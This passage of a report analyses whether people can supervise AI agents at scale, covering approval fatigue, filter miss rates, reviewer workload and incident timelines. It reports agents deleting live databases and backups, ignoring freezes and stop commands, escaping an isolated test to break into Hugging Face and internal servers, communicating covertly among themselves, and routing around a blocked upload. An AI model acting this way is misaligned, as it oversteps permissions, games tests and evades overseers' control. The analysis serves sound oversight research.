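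Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve actions this way (61%, against 67% of the rest). Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to (70%, against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, but people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness.

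*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts would take over an hour. A prompt may also tell people too little to judge the action. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

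Many developers turn permission prompts off or write rules to avoid them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that such habits may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Yan cites a review of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review they can't inspect.

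Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode unless the user has set something else. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The February figures on auto-approval therefore predate the current default on those plans.

### Products that require the user to watch

Some companies have tried to make users watch their agents work. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user left the page.

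*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used websites themselves with people who supervised an agent live as it used them. The sites contained dark patterns, which are design tricks such as boxes ticked in advance. The paper reports that supervision helped with 14 of 16 tricks. Its results show that the share of people who avoided the trick rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four, and fell for two. The largest gain was for unfavourable default settings, which 33% of people avoided when using the sites themselves and 80% avoided when supervising. Only about a dozen people seem to have met each trick in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

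Supervisors did better mostly because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They noticed fewer of the tricks than people working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

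The same people almost always checked an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. A shopping task contains one or two such requests, while a coding session may contain hundreds, which probably explains much of the difference between these participants and the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

Requiring users to watch an agent guarantees only that they are present, and it removes much of the reason to use one. GPT-6 Astra is only about a fifth quicker at short desktop tasks than a newcomer to the software, so a user who watches throughout saves very little time and mostly looks at a still screen. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 8 of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, largely because it was slow. One participant found it hard to come back later and catch up. An agent can therefore lose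 a person's attention because it is slow overall, and still act too fast in short bursts for that person to stop it.

### Errors that nobody points out

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look more closely when nothing tells them to. They had 36 people write Python functions with a coding agent, six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a mistake but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

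People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they had rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent on the repair, but it fits the older finding that slower code reviewers catch more mistakes.

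A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, supervisors will be least careful with the most reliable agents, because the visible failures that keep them alert will be rarer.

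### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds its argument on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that automation leaves people only the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them.

The argument has three steps. First, an agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast, dense stream of activity, and judge each request as an expert would. Most people can't keep this up, so they begin to approve by habit. Second, people who hand over the work lose the skill to judge it. Third, companies may treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. If they do, the next model produces more of the confident, easily skimmed output that tired reviewers approve, and reviewers check even less.

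The evidence for the first step is good, and Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, adds to it. The second step rests mainly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Dissanayake's study supports part of it. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so an overseer who lost that skill would do the job worse. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants and a single session, so it couldn't have detected a slow decline over years.

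Mitchell and colleagues present the third step as a possibility and do not show it happening at any company. Approvals would make a poor training signal because they are weak evidence that a command was safe. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, not far below the 97% of ordinary prompts that real users approve.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. People in Dissanayake's study did improve, fixing 28% of silent mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. But everyday work rarely provides such feedback, because silent mistakes can stay hidden for months.

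Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include planting errors, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and asking questions that make a reviewer think before approving a consequential action. Most of these make each check take longer. If a check grows from 8 seconds to 39, the supervision load rises almost fivefold, so careful checks are practical only if far fewer actions reach a person.

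### The share of actions that can't be undone

One way to decide which actions need a person is to send them only the ones that can't be undone. Anthropic had Claude judge 998,481 tool calls sampled from its API, each in context, and Claude rated 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Suppose 100 agents each make 2.5 calls a minute, the average pace in TraceLab, and one person spends 20 seconds checking each irreversible call.

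100 × 2.5 × 0.008 × ⅓ = 0.67

One person can keep up until the number of agents reaches 150. For the 30,000 agents working at Anthropic at any one time in August, 200 people would have to be on duty at every moment. Covering nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks would take about 840 staff. At the slower pace of 0.75 decisions a minute that Anthropic's own figures imply, about 60 people on duty would be enough.

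The result depends heavily on how long each check takes.

| What a person checks | Time per check | Load from 100 agents | People on duty for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 20 s | 83 | 25,000 |
| Irreversible calls (0.8%) | 8 s | 0.27 | 80 |
| Irreversible calls | 20 s | 0.67 | 200 |
| Irreversible calls | 39 s | 1.3 | 390 |
| Irreversible calls | 5 min | 10 | 3,000 |

Five minutes is a reasonable time for someone who has never seen the session to work out why an agent is trying to send a particular email. The developer who started the session may need less.

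The calculation also mixes two populations. The pace comes from 43 developers' coding sessions, while the 0.8% comes from Anthropic's API customers, and only about half of their calls involve software engineering. Irreversible actions may be very rare for an agent that edits a private copy of a project, but they may be most of what an agent does when it answers customers' emails.

The 0.8% figure also relies on Claude's labels. Claude could see the context of a call but not the customer's wider systems, so it couldn't tell, for example, whether the company keeps backups. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effect. Claude also judged calls one at a time, so it could have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together leak a file, as in Hossain's experiment.

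Reversible actions can also be worth referring to a person. If an agent takes a shop's website offline, the shop loses sales until someone restores it. Of the developers in Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Claude already stops to ask in some of these cases, and more than a third of the stops that Anthropic classified were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Each extra reason to involve a person raises the share of calls escalated. If 5% of calls went to a person, the 100 agents would produce a load of 4.2.

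People seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. On the API, Claude judged that a person played some part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the work later in ways the company can't observe.

### Filters: missed cases and false alarms

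At 250 calls a minute, a person can't pick out the 0.8%, so an automated filter has to. The filter can mistakenly let a dangerous action through or raise an alarm over a harmless one.

Adding reviewers can't make up for cases the filter misses, and the workload test doesn't reveal them, since a filter that escalated nothing would give reviewers no work. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in auto mode's first published tests, the filter missed 17% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. In the August experiment the miss rate was 11%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that this is still a lot of dangerous actions, although he agrees that the filter is better than constant prompts. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the filter and Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. The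 three tests used different sets of actions, so the falling rates don't show how much the filter has improved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the filter may let risky actions through when the user's intention is ambiguous or the model knows too little about the surrounding systems.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. Resilient Cyber gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic. If 100 agents together make 250 calls a minute, that is one false alarm a minute. If a person spent 20 seconds on each, the reviewer's load would rise from 0.67 to 1, leaving no spare time.

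Most alarms would also be false, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 calls, a filter with these error rates would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and raise about 400 false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so the filter would have moved approval fatigue from the developer to the reviewer.

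Anthropic avoids much of this by sending most blocked actions back to the agent. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and the harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Few actions therefore reach a person, but an agent looking for another way to do a task can find a worse one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the filter stopped it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that such workarounds can feel like overreach when the person objected to the purpose of an action and not just to one command.

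Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the filter also does better than the average user in real use. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

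### When the alerts arrive

Large AI companies already get far more alerts than people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, compiles the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week, about one or two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review.

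Spending 20 seconds on each of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week would take about 14 full-time staff. Checking every call in them would take about 1,400, if the transcripts are as long as the average TraceLab session. Whether reviewing 50 a week is enough depends on how many of the other 99,950 contain real problems, which the published figures don't include.

Averages also don't show surges. If 100 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a change that confuses one may confuse them all. If each then raises an alert in the same minute, a reviewer who takes 20 seconds per alert would need about 33 minutes to review them all, even if the day's average load was far below 1. Reid's proposal to slow or pause agents when the queue passes a set limit is meant for this situation.

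A reviewer must also be available to respond. If the harness holds an action until someone approves it, a late answer only delays the work. But waiting for people already takes up most of a coding session, around 80% in the Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote, so companies have a strong reason to let the action go ahead and send an alert afterwards. The reviewer then has to respond before the action does harm. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. If the filter misses a harmful action at 2 a.m., the damage may no longer be reversible when an engineer sees it.

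## How much time do real incidents leave for a person to step in?

Someone awake and watching might have had seconds or days to step in, depending on the incident. An engineer who learned in the morning what an agent did at 2 a.m. had no chance to stop it. The table covers seven incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, with times counted from the start of the harmful action unless noted otherwise.

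| Incident | How long the harmful action took | Until someone noticed | Until someone stopped it | What seems to have decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Unknown, probably seconds | By the next day | Nobody did | Nobody saw it happen |
| An OpenClaw agent deletes its user's email, February 2026 | Unknown | While it was happening | Unknown | Her stop commands had no effect |
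| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Unknown, by the next day | Nobody did | Speed |
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face, from May 2026 | Unknown | About four months for the full extent | Unknown | Nobody was watching |
| OpenAI's agents take over a server inside the company, June 2026 | 9 days | About a day | 9 days | Staff decided not to stop them |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | 2.4 days | Up to 2.4 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 2.4 days | Nobody at OpenAI was watching |
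| OpenAI's agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, 19 July 2026 | At least 5.5 hours | Unknown | 5.5 hours after an alert | A slow response |

### Deletions that take seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent sent Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, a single request that deleted the company's live database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

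Nine seconds is more than three times as long as the average driver needs to take over an automated car. But the driver usually gets an alert and can see the road. A person watching this agent would have had to read the request and realise that it would delete live data, even though the task was supposed to involve only a test copy. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds to judge everyday actions described in plain words. At that speed, the person would have had about one second left to press a key. Pressing it would probably have been useless, because interrupting an agent doesn't recall a request that another company's computers have already received.

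MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the entire sequence took nine seconds, so the deletion itself may have been quicker and left a person even less time to step in.

An approval prompt would have removed the time pressure, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when a prompt asked them.

Backups would normally have given PocketOS days to undo the deletion, but the agent deleted the backups in the same request. The company eventually recovered its data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and brought some clients' business to a halt.

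The Replit case is less well documented. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. His post of 18 July, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, dates the deletion to the day before. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered it on the ninth day of the project. In the post he doesn't say how long the deletion took, but a computer can delete a few thousand records in well under a second, so he probably couldn't have reacted even if he had been watching.

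He had time to step in before the deletion. In the same post, he complained that the agent constantly ignored his freezes, so he could have stopped using it on live data.

He may also have had time to act after the deletion. When he asked, the agent said the deletion couldn't be undone, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. According to the documentation, a rollback affects the development environment, so it's unclear whether it would restore a live database. But a user who wrongly believes a deletion is final may not try to undo it while that is still possible.

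### A stop that had no effect

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent connected to the inbox of Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, began deleting her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She noticed while it was happening. She wrote in a post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. It stopped only when she shut down all its processes there.

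Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, reports hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Yue wrote in a message to the agent afterwards that it had been deleting them, which is better evidence than either summary.

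If the agent had deleted one email per tool call at the average pace in TraceLab, 200 emails would have taken 80 minutes. Yue described the agent as speeding through her inbox, so it probably acted much faster or deleted many emails with each call. It would then have deleted many emails in each minute that she could not stop it.

Speed made the damage worse, but the main problem was that the stop commands failed. Yue had already noticed the deletions and wanted them to end. Using the switch took longer than noticing the problem or deciding to act, contrary to what Wiener expected. A working stop button on her phone would have saved most of the time. The instruction to confirm also relied on the model to follow it, whereas a harness that held every deletion for approval would not have depended on the model.

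### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and they ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents looking for another way to pass got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test.

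Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

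Most of the times below come from OpenAI's report. The last action on 13 July comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents internal data | 3 days 4 hours |
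| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share Hugging Face access keys with one another | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 hours |
| Early 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of machines | Under 13 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered | About a day and a half |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | Nearly 6 days |
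| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | 5.5 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | Less than a day |

The shortest gap is 26 minutes, and the others before the last action on 13 July are hours or days. Someone watching these agents would have had three days to act between the first internet access and the break-in. After the agents got the access keys, Hugging Face would have had 11 hours to cancel the keys before the first command ran on one of its machines. No step that led to the worst damage was as quick as the deletion at PocketOS.

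It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, the first day of the attack. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. It adds that the attackers moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Either way, Hugging Face probably lost many hours because a warning took too long to reach someone who could act on it.

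Part of the attack may also have ended by itself. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but they don't know why.

OpenAI was the last to notice the incident. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found that the access keys its agents had collected matched those Hugging Face had reported stolen.

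### Could anyone have kept up with the agents?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. That is almost the same pace as one coding agent in TraceLab, although Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attackers as working at machine speed. The busiest day had 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

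At 20 seconds per recovered action, reading the record around the clock would have taken 0.9 people on average and 1.8 on the busiest day. A few people working in shifts could have read all of it as it came in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed, and repeated failures are a warning sign.

This calculation understates how hard it was for the defenders to step in. Hugging Face pieced the record together afterwards, and during the attack its staff had only scattered traces among the normal activity of a large website. The record also leaves out most of what the agents did on OpenAI's side.

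The numbers were much larger at OpenAI. The 70,000 messages and files come to nearly ten a minute over the five days, so reading them at 20 seconds each would have kept about three people busy at all times. If the 1,200 agents each made 2.5 calls a minute, checking every call at that speed would have taken 1,000 people working at once, and ten thousand agents would have required more than 8,000. OpenAI did not try to supervise the test by reading every action, and nobody could have done so.

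But a supervisor wouldn't have needed to read every action. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, so a single message between them was enough to show that something had gone wrong. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange and sent over a thousand messages. A person can judge one message in seconds, provided that some system picks it out and sends it to someone.

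OpenAI says its current monitor, in which a model reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the team had then needed 5.5 hours to respond, as it did on 19 July, it would have stopped the runs at least 18 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer it offers customers, which checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI made these estimates about its own products when its staff already knew what to look for.

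Stopping an attack takes much less understanding than explaining it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of model use on their investigation, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face used AI to go through its log of the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days. A responder who had to understand the whole attack before acting would have been far too slow. But ending a test run early does little harm, so suspicion alone would have been a good enough reason to do it.

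### Alerts that people received

A timely alert might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff had received one two weeks earlier. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an internal server that supplies software to agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the server to leave messages for one another. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

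The agents carried on for another seven days, until their activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found the takeover and shut the server down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, although the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how important the messages between agents were. Agents were back on the internet less than a day after the tests resumed.

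Here the agents were slow enough and a person looked in time. The failure was one of judgement, so faster reactions would not have helped. The decision is easier to understand because the people on call were running a test of hacking ability. They expected to see hacking, and nobody outside the company seemed to be at risk.

On 19 July the responders took the right action, but slowly. The alert came at 12:03, and they began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. By 14:43 the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 15:59 they controlled the underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved the test problem it had been set.

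People judged single requests in 8 to 39 seconds in the approval experiments. Responders took 5.5 hours on 19 July because the alert was about unusual account activity and they had to find the cause. Agents that make a few calls a minute can make hundreds in that time. This is the strongest evidence from the attack that agents are too fast for people, though the delay came from the investigation and not from any limit on human reaction time.

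The June alert, the server failure and the start of the Hugging Face break-in all fell on Saturdays, and the July alert came on a Sunday. That may be a coincidence, but agents run at the same pace on weekends, when most offices are empty.

OpenAI is now building a system that ends a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, so a test would stop soon after an alert even if nobody were awake. This might not have helped in June, when staff did respond and let the run continue. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation, which would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

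### What the public record leaves out

People rarely report the incidents they catch in time. A developer who reads a prompt, sees that the command would delete a live database and refuses it has little reason to post about it. Crane posted because his company's data was gone, and Yue because she had to run. At Anthropic, a filter stopped Claude from publishing an internal report after an upload failed, and that incident is public only because the company chose it as an example. Reported incidents therefore make people look worse at stepping in than they are. The same bias affects Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the incidents he analysed.

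Incidents that nobody has noticed are also missing, and their absence has the opposite effect. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May. According to the Straits Times version of the story, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. There is no evidence that they got in. OpenAI's August report had described the theft of one user's access key on 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond that. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

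The probing was also a missed chance to step in. By about 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

Four of the seven incidents in the table come from OpenAI, largely because it published a timeline accurate to the minute, so the table doesn't show that its agents cause more than half of all incidents. The 1,200 agents were also unusual, because most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, and that ran without the usual safeguards. An ordinary coding agent is much more likely to make one bad request during a routine task, as Cursor did at PocketOS, and the person supervising it is then unlikely to have three days to step in.

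## How do agents compare with trading and recommender systems?

A few people working in shifts could have kept up with the recorded actions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Stock exchanges and online platforms have long run systems that take far too many actions for people to follow. Their operators and regulators have mostly stopped trying to check individual actions and now supervise the systems in other ways.

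### Trading in microseconds

When the price of a share-index future jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere briefly remain at the old price. Trading firms race to buy those shares before the sellers can cancel, a practice economists call latency arbitrage. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. It used nine weeks of the exchange's full message traffic from autumn 2015, because ordinary market data leave out the orders that arrived too late.

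The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The fastest firms could respond to a message from the exchange in 29 microseconds, nearly 7,000 times as fast as a person reacts to an expected light. In about 4% of races, the order that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

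Races in the average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average prize per race was about £2.

NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* uses 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, or about 100,000 a minute. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take about 33,000 people working throughout the trading day. Trading firms have probably become faster since 2015.

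### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 p.m. a large trader began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while the same trader had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

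Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, told the US Senate that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second at 2:45:28. The exchange's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators described its effect in much the same way.

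No person could have judged the fall and halted the market in half a second. The software could because it responded only to the price movement, whatever its cause. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and researchers were still arguing about the cause years later.

The trader who launched the sale had 13 minutes to cancel it before the pause, but the program was following its instructions, so there was no malfunction to notice.

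Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered, and some traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, which no longer recognised when it had completed an order. The new code reused the setting that switched the old function on.

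When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server began filling customers' orders repeatedly. In 45 minutes, 212 orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want and lost more than $460 million on them, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff could have found the problem before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the old function. The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

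Senior staff also noticed the positions building up as soon as the market opened, so the remaining time went to diagnosis and repair. The positions were in an account that held trades from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell which source was responsible. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the same fault then appeared on those servers.

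### Speed and diagnosis

Knight's staff needed to understand the fault to repair the system, but a huge position that nobody could explain was reason enough to disconnect it. They may have hesitated because the system also carried ordinary customers' orders and handled at least 1% of all US share trading. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem on 19 July 2026, when they spent most of their five-and-a-half-hour response looking for a cause.

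Knight's slow diagnosis was expensive because its system traded so quickly. If the system had traded at the average pace of a coding agent, 2.5 actions a minute, it would have made about 112 trades in the same 45 minutes. At Knight's average loss of $115 a trade, it would have lost about $13,000.

An automatic limit could have stopped the losses long before anyone understood them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

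Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

### Limits and halts in trading

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or look erroneous or duplicated. A broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million to settle, according to the SEC (2013).

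EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A kill function can't undo completed trades, so it would have limited Knight's loss only if someone had used it early.

Exchanges can halt trading without relying on any one firm's staff. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. They also pause trading in a single company's shares for at least five minutes if the price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds.

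Trading stays fast under these controls because a person chooses the limit in advance, with time to think, and software applies it at the speed of the market. But the limit has to fit a situation nobody has seen yet. Aquilina and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, in which exchanges process orders in batches instead of one at a time, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier brings no advantage. They estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

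### How many decisions platforms make

Articles 17 and 24(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) require platforms to give users a statement of reasons whenever they restrict content, and to send each statement to a public database (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*). In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, which is 21 million a day, or about 14,700 a minute.

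Checking each decision for 20 seconds would take about 4,900 people on duty at all times, or 20,600 staff working 40-hour weeks. Checking for 8 seconds would take about 2,000 people on duty, and 39 seconds would take about 9,500.

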